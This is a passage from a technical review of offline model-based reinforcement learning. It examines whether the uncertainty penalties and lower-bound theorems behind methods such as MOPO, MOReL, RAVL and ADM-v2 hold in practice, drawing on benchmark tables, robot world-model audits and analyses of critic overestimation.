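The experiment tests the policies trained with each penalty, but it does not directly test any of the three properties. An estimator whose estimates were all a hundred times too small could produce the same scores if λ were a hundred times larger.

### COMBO's regression

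In the COMBO paper, Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested MOPO's estimator more directly. For the jumping task and the task of running at an angle, they rescaled both the estimates and the true errors to between 0 and 1, then fitted a straight line to predict one from the other. They concluded that the estimator "struggles to predict the true model error". They show the fit as a plot and give no correlation coefficient in the text.

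This tests correlation. The rescaling removes information about whether the estimates were too high or too low, and a constant estimate equal to the largest error would fail the test despite being a valid upper bound.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggest that poor uncertainty estimates might be the main reason MOPO did worse than COMBO on these tasks. MOPO's own ablation counts against this explanation for the jumping task. With the true error as the penalty, MOPO scored 3,819, far below COMBO's 5,309, so a better estimator alone would probably not have brought MOPO level with COMBO. On the other task, MOPO's estimator raised the score from 19 to 2,531, so an estimator that predicts the error poorly can evidently still keep a policy away from the most damaging errors.

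### Rank correlations on exploited models

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six estimators on a running and a hopping robot. In their first test, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and measured its errors on datasets that other policies had collected with the same robot.

The second test covered the states that a policy reaches when it exploits the model. It used the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most, chosen from policies trained in the model without any penalty. Each simulated state and action was replayed in the real simulator to find the true next state. The table gives rank correlations between estimate and error, averaged over datasets. A value of 1 means the estimate ranks all transitions correctly by error, and 0 means no relation.

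| Estimator | Running, other datasets | Running, exploited model | Hopping, other datasets | Hopping, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For normally distributed data, a rank correlation of 0.79 means the estimate puts about one pair of transitions in five in the wrong order, and a correlation of 0.61 means it misorders more than one in four. Two other estimators did much worse. On the running robot with an exploited model, the estimator based on the variance of the networks' log-likelihoods had a correlation of 0.04, and the one based on the divergence of one network from the rest had a correlation of −0.02.

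Lu and colleagues chose correlations partly because the scale of the penalty does not affect them. This makes the comparison between estimators fair, but correlations don't show whether any estimator is an upper bound on the true error. The policies in the second test were also trained without a penalty. MOPO includes the error estimate in the training objective, so a policy benefits from finding state-action pairs where the predicted reward is high and the estimate is too low. The correlation on the pairs such a policy visits could be lower than in the table.

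### Spikes and distance from the data

Lu and colleagues found that the median error over 30,000 rollouts rose with the number of steps in almost every dataset. Within a single rollout, however, errors came as spikes, after which the model often recovered. A penalty has to catch these spikes, so the researchers tested how well the estimators detected them, defining spikes as the largest 10, 5 or 1 per cent of errors.

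With spikes defined as the top 1 per cent of errors, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for a randomly chosen spike than for a randomly chosen ordinary step 93 per cent of the time, and MOPO's estimator was higher 92 per cent of the time. But spikes are so rare that false alarms on even a small share of ordinary steps can outnumber them. Average precision, the share of flagged steps that are real spikes, averaged over thresholds, was only 0.25 for the ensemble standard deviation and 0.20 for MOPO's estimator, compared with about 0.01 for an uninformative estimator. These detectors are useful, but MOReL's theorem requires one that misses no error above α.

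The estimators were worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs than at recognising large errors. Lu and colleagues measured how far each simulated state-action pair lay from its nearest neighbour in the data. The ensemble standard deviation ranked a pair from the top 10 per cent of distances above one from the rest 79 per cent of the time, and did the same for the top 10 per cent of errors 90 per cent of the time. In one rollout of a hopping task, the model made a large error among familiar states and later predicted accurately in unfamiliar ones.

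Lu and colleagues suggest that a low error estimate far from the data may be a strength of model-based methods, because it lets the policy train on new situations that the model predicts correctly. A penalty based only on distance from the data would discourage this. The benefit depends on the model being right in those situations. They could check this in their experiment because the simulator supplied the true next state, which an offline user doesn't have.

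### Why networks can agree and still be wrong

Some geometry shows when disagreement is large enough to cover the error. Suppose two networks both miss the true next state by a distance r, and the angle between their errors is θ. The distance between their predictions is

2r · sin(θ/2)

If two networks each miss the true value by a distance r, and the angle between their errors is θ, their predictions differ by 2r sin(θ/2). This disagreement is at least r only if θ is 60 degrees or more. Independent errors in many variables tend to be nearly at right angles, which gives a disagreement of about 1.41r, more than the error itself. If the networks err in almost the same direction, with θ = 10 degrees, the disagreement is only 0.17r. With a single variable such as temperature, two networks that are both too high or both too low by the same amount agree completely.

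Networks in an ensemble often err in the same direction because they share data, architecture and training method. Benechehab and colleagues divide the error in a deterministic environment into estimation error, which comes from having too few records, and approximation error, which occurs when the model class cannot represent the true dynamics. Random starting weights and resampled records mainly expose estimation error. If every network extrapolates heat loss from mild nights in the same way, more records from mild nights will bring their predictions for −15 degrees closer together but no closer to the truth.

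A second cause is feature collapse, which Lu and colleagues cite in explaining why the estimators can miss unfamiliar inputs. Each network converts its input into an internal representation before making a prediction, and training may map very different inputs to nearly the same representation. A network that represents a night at −15 degrees much like one at −5 will predict a similar temperature for both, with a similarly small standard deviation. MOPO's estimator and MOReL's can therefore both fail at the same pair.

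Adding networks to an ensemble can raise but never lower the largest disagreement or the largest standard deviation, so both error estimates can only become more conservative. But a new network that makes the same errors as the existing ones does not raise the estimates where those errors occur. Lu and colleagues found that adding networks improved the estimates' correlation with the true error in some settings and weakened it in others, so no ensemble size was best in general. No estimator can be valid outside the data without an assumption about the environment, so no rule for combining the networks' outputs can guarantee a bound there on its own.

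### Choosing the penalty weight

If u were an upper bound on the model error, λ could be calculated from γ and the size or smoothness of the value function. In practice, λ also has to correct the scale of u, which depends on the estimator and the size of the ensemble. An estimator based on a maximum grows as networks are added, so a λ that suits four networks may be too large for twelve. The ensemble standard deviation changed least with the number of networks.

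Lu and colleagues ran an automated search over the estimator, λ, the number of networks and the rollout length, separately for each of twelve D4RL datasets. The original MOPO experiments had used only 1 and 5 for λ and for the rollout length. The search selected rollouts of 5 to 47 steps. For the six datasets where it selected the ensemble standard deviation as the estimator, λ ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. The average score was 65.2, against 34.2 for their own run of MOPO with its usual settings. Newer methods have since scored higher, but the gap shows how much performance depended on settings that the theorem does not specify.

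The search chose λ by policy performance, so its result is not an estimate of the λ required for a lower bound. On a given dataset, a small penalty may produce the best policy even when the penalised return exceeds the true return. A simpler scheme in the same paper adjusts λ during training to keep the penalty near a fixed target. With one target for all datasets and rollouts of 20 steps, the average score was 49.0. This scheme removes the need to tune λ for each robot, but its target for the average penalty is unrelated to the size of the model's error.

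### Calibration on held-out records

The study by Benechehab and colleagues is mainly about calibration. They compared an ensemble with single networks, including an autoregressive one, on four datasets for the hopping robot. The autoregressive network predicts the state variables one at a time, each with the help of those before it, so it can represent dependencies between them.

Calibration was tested on a held-out tenth of each dataset by checking where each true value fell in the predicted distribution. For a calibrated model, a tenth of the true values fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest departure from this pattern, with 0 for perfect calibration. It was between 0.19 and 0.23 for the ensemble and between 0.06 and 0.13 for the autoregressive network.

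The ensemble was miscalibrated. Its predicted spread was too wide, with true values clustering near the middle of its predictions. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each network already predicts the right spread and that differences between the networks' means then widen the combined distribution. For a lower bound, overestimating the spread on average is safer than underestimating it.

They also report the share of held-out records to which a model gives a likelihood close to zero, which is closer to a count of failures. This share was about 1 in 10,000 for the ensemble on every dataset and at most 4 in 10,000 for the single networks. However, a near-zero likelihood is not the same as an error above MOPO's penalty. As with conformal intervals, a low failure rate on the old policies' records also does not guarantee a low rate for a new policy.

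The autoregressive network also lost its advantage on longer predictions. Ten steps ahead, its calibration was worse than the ensemble's on three of the four datasets. Policies trained with it still scored 64 to 71 on the three datasets that did not come from a random policy, compared with 14 to 32 for the ensemble. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the researchers used real returns to select the best policy from each run. The ensemble's estimate was more cautious but gave worse policies, so a good policy score does not show that an estimator is closer to an upper bound.

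### Distance to the nearest record

*SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) estimates model error from a search through the dataset rather than from the ensemble. It takes a simulated transition (the state, the action and the predicted next state) and finds the most similar recorded transition. If D is the distance between the two, the error estimate is log(1 + D). An ensemble still predicts the next state but no longer determines the penalty.

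They tested it on 15 D4RL datasets, with 10,000 simulated transitions for each, again from policies trained without a penalty. Its rank correlation with the true error averaged 0.83, compared with 0.70 for MOPO's estimator and 0.71 for MOReL's, and was the highest on 11 of the 15 datasets. On six of the datasets, searching on the state and action alone gave an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.83 when the search also included the predicted next state. Using the new estimate in MOPO raised the average score from 59.7 to 69.3.

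Distance has an advantage that the correlations don't show, which is that a simple assumption turns it into an upper bound. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the true next state changes by at most L per unit of distance between state-action pairs. Let ŝ' be the predicted next state, s' the true one and s₀' the next state in the nearest record. Then

distance(ŝ', s') ≤ distance(ŝ', s₀') + distance(s₀', s') ≤ D + L·D = (1 + L)D

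The first step is the triangle inequality, and the second holds because neither part of the transition can be further from the record than the whole transition. This bound holds however closely the networks agree, but it still needs a value for L, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

SUMO's estimate does not keep this property, because the logarithm shrinks large distances. If the coldest recorded night is −5 degrees, a simulated night at −15 has a D of about 10 and an estimate of 2.4, which is less than the networks' 6-degree error. In MOPO, SUMO also divides all estimates by the largest one and multiplies them by the maximum reward, which removes their original scale. Qiao and colleagues argue that their estimate is theoretically linked to total variation. But if the model and the environment are both deterministic, a prediction that is off by 0.1 degrees makes the total variation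 distance 1, while the estimate is at most log(1.1), or about 0.1, if the dataset contains the same state and action.

In a random environment, even (1 + L)D can fail to bound the model's error. For the recorded heat pump, where COMBO's bound also failed, each simulated success exactly matches a recorded one, so D is 0 even though the model's probability is wrong by 0.6.

SUMO and the second test by Lu and colleagues both produce an estimate and a true error for every simulated transition. The same data could show how often, and by what factor, the error exceeds the estimate, including for policies trained with the penalty. The correlation coefficients in the two papers cannot show this.

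## Do the implemented algorithms optimise the quantity in the theorems?

MOPO and MOReL would depart from their theorems even if their error estimates were valid. Both theorems concern a policy's return over rollouts of unlimited length that start where the policy would start in the real environment. The code used for MOPO's experiments usually simulates only one or five steps from recorded states, and a critic estimates the rest of the return. The critic can be so wrong that the algorithm fails even with a perfect dynamics model.

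### MOPO's Algorithm 2

The algorithm in MOPO's theorem has two steps: penalise the rewards, then run any reinforcement learning algorithm in the model until it converges. For their experiments, Yu and colleagues used a longer procedure, Algorithm 2 in their appendix:

1. Train seven neural networks on the dataset and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network predicts the reward as well as the next state.
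2. Draw a state at random from the dataset and simulate h steps from it, using one of the five networks, chosen at random, for each step.
3. Subtract λu from each predicted reward and store the simulated transitions.
4. Update the critic and the policy with the algorithm SAC, on batches of 256 transitions. Five per cent of each batch comes from the dataset and the rest from the simulations. Then return to step 2.

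Some of these departures probably do little harm. In tests by Yu and colleagues, MBPO, which is MOPO without the penalty, scored higher on 6 of the 12 D4RL datasets when its batches left out the recorded transitions. The learned reward needs its own error allowance, but that allowance grows only linearly with the horizon. SAC also adds a bonus for acting randomly, so its critic doesn't estimate the penalised return exactly.

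For the jumping robot and the robot that had to run at an angle, Yu and colleagues simulated rollouts with uniformly random actions instead of the policy's actions because the results were better. They suggest that random actions explore unfamiliar states more thoroughly.

The penalised value of a state-action pair depends only on its penalised reward and the values of the possible next states. A critic that satisfied this relation at every pair the policy visits in the model would give L(π), wherever the rollouts started and however short they were. But training enforces the relation only at pairs that have a transition in the simulations or the records, and short rollouts leave some pairs out.

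### The settings and the theory

The table compares the settings in the two papers' appendices with the theoretical ones, for γ = 0.99.

| Setting | In the theorem | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO's λ | 99 for rewards from 0 to 1, or 495 for rewards from 0 to 5 | 1 on eight D4RL datasets, 5 on two, 2 on one and 0.5 on one |
| MOPO's rollout length | Unlimited | 5 steps on eight datasets and 1 step on four |
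| MOReL's threshold | A total variation distance α, with a slack of about 20 at α = 0.001 if rewards run from −1 to 1 | The average disagreement between networks on the dataset, plus β standard deviations |
| MOReL's rollout length | Unlimited | 400 or 500 steps, unless the detector stops the rollout |

The two sets of values for λ are not directly comparable. In the theory, λ multiplies a total variation distance, which has no units and cannot exceed 1, whereas in MOPO's implementation it multiplies a predicted standard deviation, which depends on the units of the state variables. If a robot's speed were recorded in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, the standard deviation for speed would be 100 times as large, and λ would have to be smaller to keep the penalty the same.

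The Wasserstein version of the theorem allows a rough comparison, since it also measures error in units of the state. In that version, λ is γ times the Lipschitz constant of the value function, so λ = 1 is large enough only if the value changes by at most about 1 per unit of distance. Kidambi and colleagues note that forward speed is the main component of the reward in most of these tasks. If each unit of missing speed reduces the reward by 1 per step and the robot recovers a tenth of the missing speed at each step, the earlier formula for the Lipschitz constant gives a λ of about 9. A λ of 1 could still give a lower bound if u overstated the error enough, but it was not chosen for that reason.

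### MOReL's practical version

MOReL's implementation is closer to its theorem. Kidambi and colleagues add the robot's speed to the state so that they can compute the reward from the predicted state with a known formula. Their rollouts last 400 or 500 steps, which omits little of the return, because at γ = 0.99 rewards after step 400 carry less than 2 per cent of the total weight. They train the policy with a natural policy gradient method, which estimates from many simulated trajectories how to change the policy. For the hopping robot, they use 50 trajectories per update and 500 updates. The theorem allows for an imperfect planner through ε_plan, but nobody knows how large ε_plan is after 500 updates.

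The threshold departs further from the theorem, in which α is a fixed tolerance and a poor model should lead to more unknown pairs. Kidambi and colleagues compute the largest disagreement between any two networks at each recorded state-action pair, and set the threshold at the mean of these values plus β standard deviations. They try β in steps of 5, up to the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the data. The threshold is therefore looser for datasets on which the networks disagree more.

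An experiment with the hopping robot shows how the threshold affects the policy. In this test, entering an unknown region ended the rollout with no extra penalty.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the data | Real return |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,028 |
| No detector | 2,810 |

The best threshold was the smallest of those tested that marks every recorded pair as known. Stricter thresholds did worse, and the strictest did worse than no detector. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this partly to optimisation, because frequent early endings make the pessimistic MDP change abruptly, which makes training slow or noisy. The theorem's slack shrinks as α does, but the planner's error can grow.

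### Perfect dynamics, worse policies

If model error were the only obstacle, a better model should give a better policy. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The experiment uses MOBILE, a later method that penalises disagreement between the Bellman backups of several models. Under the true dynamics there is no disagreement, so the penalty is zero. MOPO's penalty would also be zero, because the true dynamics of the simulated robots contain no noise.

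The table gives D4RL scores averaged over six runs. "Mixed" data come from a policy in training, and the last dataset for each robot combines half-trained and expert behaviour. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, half-trained | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Running, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
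| Running, half-trained and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopping, half-trained | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopping, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopping, half-trained and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walking, half-trained | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walking, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walking, half-trained and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

When a perfect model replaced the learned one, MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" in this setting, which is true of five of the nine datasets. On two of the datasets for the running robot, the perfect model made almost no difference.

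They extend the conclusion to every method that penalises uncertainty about the dynamics, because all of them reduce to the same procedure when the penalty is zero. The reduction holds for MOPO and its close relatives, which use short rollouts. They also include MOReL, but its rollouts of 400 or 500 steps make it a different procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that MOReL would fail. They expect COMBO to fail too, but its penalty does not vanish when the model is perfect, and they did not test it with the true dynamics.

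### States the critic never learns about

A k-step rollout visits states s₀ to s_k. Each transition updates the critic's value at the earlier state, using its current value at the later one. So s_k supplies a value for the update at s_{k−1} but gets no update from this rollout. This is harmless if other rollouts reach the same state at an earlier step. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it earlier. Training uses the critic's values at such states but never corrects them.

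Suppose the coldest house in the heating log is at 15 degrees, and a house loses at most one degree an hour. A five-hour rollout can then reach 10 degrees only at its last step. Even if the simulator is perfect, no simulated hour starts at 10 degrees, so training never corrects the critic's value for that state. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99, and suppose the critic values the house at 10 degrees at 100, although its true value is 0. Leaving the boiler off from 15 degrees then looks worth at least 0.99⁵ × 100, or about 95. If heating the house properly is worth 80, the policy will leave the boiler off.

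A rollout that stops after h steps still gives a lower bound if its final state is assigned V_min, the worst possible value. MOPO's implementation uses the critic's estimate instead, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. With five-step rollouts and γ = 0.99, this estimate is discounted by only about 5 per cent in the value at the start of the rollout.

Training a neural-network critic also changes its values at states it is never trained on, whereas in a table those values would be wrong but fixed. Suppose rollouts last one step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network's extrapolation always makes an edge-of-reach state worth 2 per cent more than the state before it. Each update then sets the earlier state's value to the reward plus 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times its current value. Because this factor exceeds 1, the value grows without limit. The policy increases the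 overestimation by choosing the actions that lead to the most overestimated states.

Sims and colleagues observed this kind of growth with a learned model and no penalty. On the walking robot's half-trained and expert data, the critic's values rose beyond 10¹⁰. The average reward in the rollouts was 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics, which gives a return of about 400. The critic's values would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step, so overestimated rewards can't explain the growth. This evidence only covers states within a few steps of the data, though, and the model may be much less accurate over longer rollouts.

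Sims and colleagues isolated the cause in a simpler experiment. An agent moved around a plane, each action shifted its position by a known amount, and rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the task's 30. Although the dynamics were exact, performance improved only for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for positions it had not reached before, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. Training succeeded when they supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone, a correction that affected only 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

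### Pessimism in the critic

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the penalty on the dynamics and trains several critics, usually ten. Each update uses the lowest of their values for the next state:

new Q(s,a) = r + γ × the smallest Qᵢ(s', π(s')) over all critics i

The critics' value estimates are similar at states where they have had plenty of training, so taking the minimum changes little. Their estimates differ at edge-of-reach states, which makes the minimum low and discourages the policy from going there. An additional term in the training objective encourages differences between the critics.

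With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 on twelve datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. The test with the true dynamics slightly favoured RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of the additional term, while MOBILE had no penalty left to tune. That advantage is unlikely to explain differences of 80 or 90 points.

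No theorem shows that RAVL's values are lower bounds. Ten critics can all overestimate the same state, which makes their minimum too high. RAVL also has no protection against model errors where the critics have had plenty of training. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that other environments may need both kinds of pessimism. In their tests on tasks where the agent sees only images, keeping a penalty for model uncertainty improved RAVL's results.

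They also suggest that earlier penalties worked by accident, because a model tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These correlations are consistent with their explanation but too weak to show that it accounts for most of MOPO's success.

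### Why the theorem survives

A perfect model satisfies MOPO's condition with u = 0. L(π) then equals J(π) for every policy, and the theorem guarantees that a policy maximising L is optimal. The walking robot's score of 7 doesn't contradict this guarantee, because the algorithm never found such a policy. The score doesn't contradict the lower bound either, because the critic's value, which exploded, no longer estimated L.

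The gap between the theorems and the implementation comes from the instruction to run any reinforcement learning algorithm until it converges. SAC with five-step rollouts from recorded states does not solve the penalised MDP, even approximately, when the critic depends on states it never trains on. A user could estimate L for the finished policy without the critic, by simulating the policy from the starting states for several hundred steps and adding up the penalised rewards. This would immediately expose the bad policy if the simulation used the true dynamics, but with a learned model the result would still depend on a valid u.

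### Any-step models

Longer rollouts reduce the critic's influence. At γ = 0.99, its estimate of the final state's value has a weight of 0.95 in a 5-step rollout, 0.53 in a 64-step rollout and 0.006 in a 512-step rollout. Long rollouts can also pass through states that short ones reach only at the end. But an ordinary model predicts each state from its own previous prediction, so its errors accumulate.

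*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested MOPO with rollouts that lasted the whole episode, and MOPO's average score over twelve D4RL datasets fell from 70.3 to 36.5. On data from a half-trained policy, the hopping robot's score rose from 62.8 to 104.2, but the walking robot's fell from 84.1 to 27.0 and the running robot's from 73.0 to −1.0. Short rollouts also did the least harm to the running robot under the true dynamics, so it had little to gain from longer ones.

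In 2025, Lin and colleagues introduced an any-step dynamics model that reduces the accumulation of errors. It takes a state and a sequence of k actions and predicts the state k steps later, without predicting the states in between. With a maximum of eight steps, the model can feed a prediction back into itself once every eight steps instead of at every step. It can also predict the same state from several earlier ones, and the spread of these predictions serves as an uncertainty estimate in place of an ensemble. The model averaged 81.0 with short rollouts but 56.4 with full-length ones.

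The 2026 successor, ADM-v2, changes the network so that it encodes the starting state once and then reads only the actions, whereas the original model receives the starting state again with every action. Lin and colleagues report more accurate predictions and an average score of 87.6 with full-length rollouts, the highest in their comparison. On four datasets for the hopping and walking robots, ADM-v2 was the only one of five models whose scores improved consistently as rollouts grew from 10 to 1,000 steps.

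This removes most of the gap due to short rollouts, but the other departures remain. ADM-v2 still starts from recorded states, trains a critic and needs a weight for its uncertainty penalty. Lin and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists if their estimator is admissible. They infer admissibility from the estimator's correlation of 0.928 with the model's error on one dataset, but a correlation does not establish an upper bound on that error.

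Their bound on the difference between simulated and true returns is also uninformative for a policy that clearly departs from the one that produced the data, however good the model is. The bound is the sum of a term for the model's error and a term for the difference between the two policies. With at most eight steps per prediction, γ = 0.99 and rewards from −1 to 1, the model term is about 2,560 times the largest model error, compared with 19,800 times for a one-step model. The policy term is about 20,200 times the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. A distance of 0.01 therefore adds 202 to the bound, which is more than the whole range of returns.

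### The case against pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* questions whether a lower bound is the right objective. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, instead maximises the average return over a set of plausible models of the environment. In principle, this average weights each model by its probability given the data, but NEUBAY uses an ensemble and weights every network equally.

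The argument starts with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The data come only from the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine and wins about 50 rounds. An agent that maximises the average return, and remembers what has happened so far, tries the second machine for a while and then keeps to the better one. Suppose the trial takes ten rounds. If the second machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, this agent wins about 90 rounds, 40 more than the penalised agent. If the second machine pays out 10 per cent of the time, it wins about 46, four fewer.

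This trade is attractive because a losing round does little harm and the agent can go back. But an agent that lets a house freeze for ten hours may damage the pipes permanently. The average return over models is also not a lower bound on the return in the true environment, which may be as low as the return in the worst model. NEUBAY therefore does not provide a lower-bound guarantee, but is an alternative for users who can accept some failures while the agent adapts.

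NEUBAY does not use pessimism, so it controls the critic's errors with long rollouts, typically between 64 and 512 steps. Versions with short rollouts failed because the critic severely overestimated values, in line with the findings of Sims and colleagues. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where staying close to the data helps least.

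### How researchers choose the amount of pessimism

Yu and colleagues tried λ and h at 1 and 5 on each D4RL dataset and reported the combination with the best final score in the real simulator, averaged over three runs. On two datasets they used other values of λ that worked better. Kidambi and colleagues also state that they set their parameters with rollouts in the real environment. They chose β separately for each dataset and kept the other settings the same for each robot. For a new task, they advise increasing the pessimism if a policy's value in the pessimistic MDP is well above its real value, but an offline user can't make that comparison.

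This kind of tuning uses returns from the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to do without. Choosing the best of several noisy results also overstates performance. On the hopping robot's mixed data, MOPO's scores had a standard deviation of 24.7 between runs. If four settings were equally good, the highest of their three-run averages would exceed the true average by about 15 points. Fresh runs with the chosen setting would remove this bias, but the choice of setting would still depend on real returns.

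The penalised return cannot replace those real returns for choosing λ. For any policy, it falls or stays the same as λ rises, so picking the λ with the highest penalised return would always mean picking λ = 0.

COMBO's offline rule for choosing β shows that selection is possible without real returns, though the rule can't certify a lower bound. Held-out prediction error can also be computed offline, but Yang and colleagues found it a poor guide to which model would produce a good policy. Their active selection method tests some of the policies in the real environment, so it is openly not strictly offline. The tuning behind MOPO's and MOReL's scores also uses real returns, but it happens before the reported method begins.

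## Has the bound been seen to hold, and could it justify deploying a policy?

Testing a lower bound directly requires comparing a policy's pessimistic value with its true return. Few papers report both, and most give only the true return, as a benchmark score. A policy can score well even if its pessimistic value was far above its true return.

### Pessimistic value against true return

Kidambi and colleagues compared the policy's return in the pessimistic MDP with its return in the real simulator during training. They used four simulated robots: one that hops, one that runs, one that walks and one with four legs. Each dataset held a million steps collected by one half-trained policy. The pessimistic value rose steadily, the real return stayed close to it, and the pessimistic value never exceeded the real return by much.

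A bound that close would be useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy. The hopping robot's data came from a policy with a return of about 1,000, and the final policy's return was 3,642. An owner who trusted the pessimistic value would have correctly replaced the old policy with the new one.

The evidence is thin, though. The paper reports scores for 20 combinations of robot and dataset and for 12 D4RL datasets, but it plots this comparison for only four. Kidambi and colleagues also chose MOReL's settings using rollouts in the real environment, which a strictly offline user can't do. Even if the four robots counted as independent trials, four successes would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 successes without a failure. The many points along one learning curve add little because they share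 a dataset and a model.

The plot also leaves out the return in the model without pessimism. If the model is accurate, that return would also be close to the true return, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement is due to pessimism. The result can't be attributed to MOReL's theorem either, because a threshold on the disagreement between four networks does not guarantee the error limit that the theorem assumes.

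### Where the value in the model was too high

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) show what happens when the penalty is too weak. They trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. As in MOPO, they subtracted a penalty from the reward, in this case λ times the disagreement among five predictions of the next state. They then compared reward in the model with performance outside it for several values of λ.

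| Penalty weight λ | In the model | Outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High reward | Collisions, or no walking at all |
| 1.0 | Reward rises steadily | Stable walking |
| 2.0 or more | The policy stays where disagreement is low | The robot stands still or barely moves |

If the plotted reward already includes the penalty, the bound failed in the first row. If it doesn't, the row still shows that a small penalty fails to stop model exploitation. Either way, the problem could not be detected from the reward in the model, because the worst policies had high rewards there. Tests outside the model were needed to show that 1.0 was the right penalty weight.

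In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) independently examined the same system. He rebuilt the dynamics model, trained policies inside it and tested them in his own hand-built physics simulation of the robot. Policies from three rebuilt models had returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in the model, but all three fell in every test episode. A policy trained in the model released by Li and colleagues had the lowest return in the model, 2.07, but fell least often, in 10 per cent of episodes.

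The rebuilt models each had a single network, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Singh then added five prediction heads and the penalty. One of the resulting policies stood still and the other fell in every episode.

The recording that Singh trained on explains much of this. It has 10,000 rows of good walking and no falls, so the models had no example of a fall. The policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of the episodes simulated by the single-network models, but in all 80 episodes of the physics test. Their simulated states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a policy known to walk.

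The penalty's scale is also a problem. In the released model, disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But it had to be multiplied by 6.6 after one step, and by 31 after 100, to cover 68 per cent of outcomes as a calibrated standard deviation would. The λ needed therefore grows about fivefold between steps 1 and 100, so a fixed value will be too small for late steps or too large for early ones. Even with the larger multiplier, the penalty would leave about a third of outcomes uncovered, well short of an upper bound on the error.

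Singh also trained new models on a larger dataset of 6 million transitions, which he generated in his physics simulation. In one of these models, simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during policy training. The penalties outweighed any reward the robot could get by walking, and ending the episode stopped them. Singh attributes part of the failure to mistakes in his training procedure, including far too few passes over the data, so it isn't good evidence that large datasets don't help.

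His last experiment bears on what an owner could check before deployment. He briefly trained 18 copies of the released model on more data from the physics simulation. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original at both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced failing policies. In a secondary analysis, running a policy already known to walk in the learned model, to see if it still walked, was a much better check than prediction accuracy. An offline user can often do this with the behaviour policy, because the log contains its real return. This check can expose a bad model, but passing it doesn't show that the model is accurate for a new policy that visits different states. All of Singh's tests took place in simulation, with one robot on flat ground.

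### High scores from wrong rewards

Another reason not to read benchmark scores as support for the bound is that policies can score well even when trained with the wrong rewards. For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues (a different group) trained about 16,000 agents. On several datasets, the policies did well even with zero, random or negated rewards. With zero rewards, no correct lower bound on the return being optimised can be above 0, so a good score doesn't show whether the bound is close to the return we care about.

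The explanation is that an episode stops when a hopping robot falls, so long recordings are mostly good ones. A pessimistic algorithm treats whatever follows a short recording as the worst case, so it favours behaviour that can continue within the data. In the hopping robot's half-trained data, the score is almost proportional to episode length, and a policy that stays within the data keeps the robot upright whatever the rewards are.

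The effect disappears where the data lack this pattern. Every recording of the running robot lasts 1,000 steps, and in most cases wrong rewards gave policies no better than imitation. A policy can stay within the mixed data for the hopping and walking robots in many ways, some of them poor, and policies trained on these data with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true ones. ATAC and PSPI, two algorithms with proven pessimism, handled wrong rewards best, while CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walking robot.

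The proof that MOReL gives a policy this incentive to stay within the data also covers MOPO, CPPO and ARMOR. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that does nearly as well as possible under every reward function that agrees with the recorded rewards on the data and differs from them elsewhere. The paper calls this property admissibility, which is unrelated to the admissibility of an error estimator. One of these reward functions imposes a large penalty outside the data, so the policy can seldom leave the data. These results are about the idealised algorithms, so they apply to the code only as far as the code is pessimistic.

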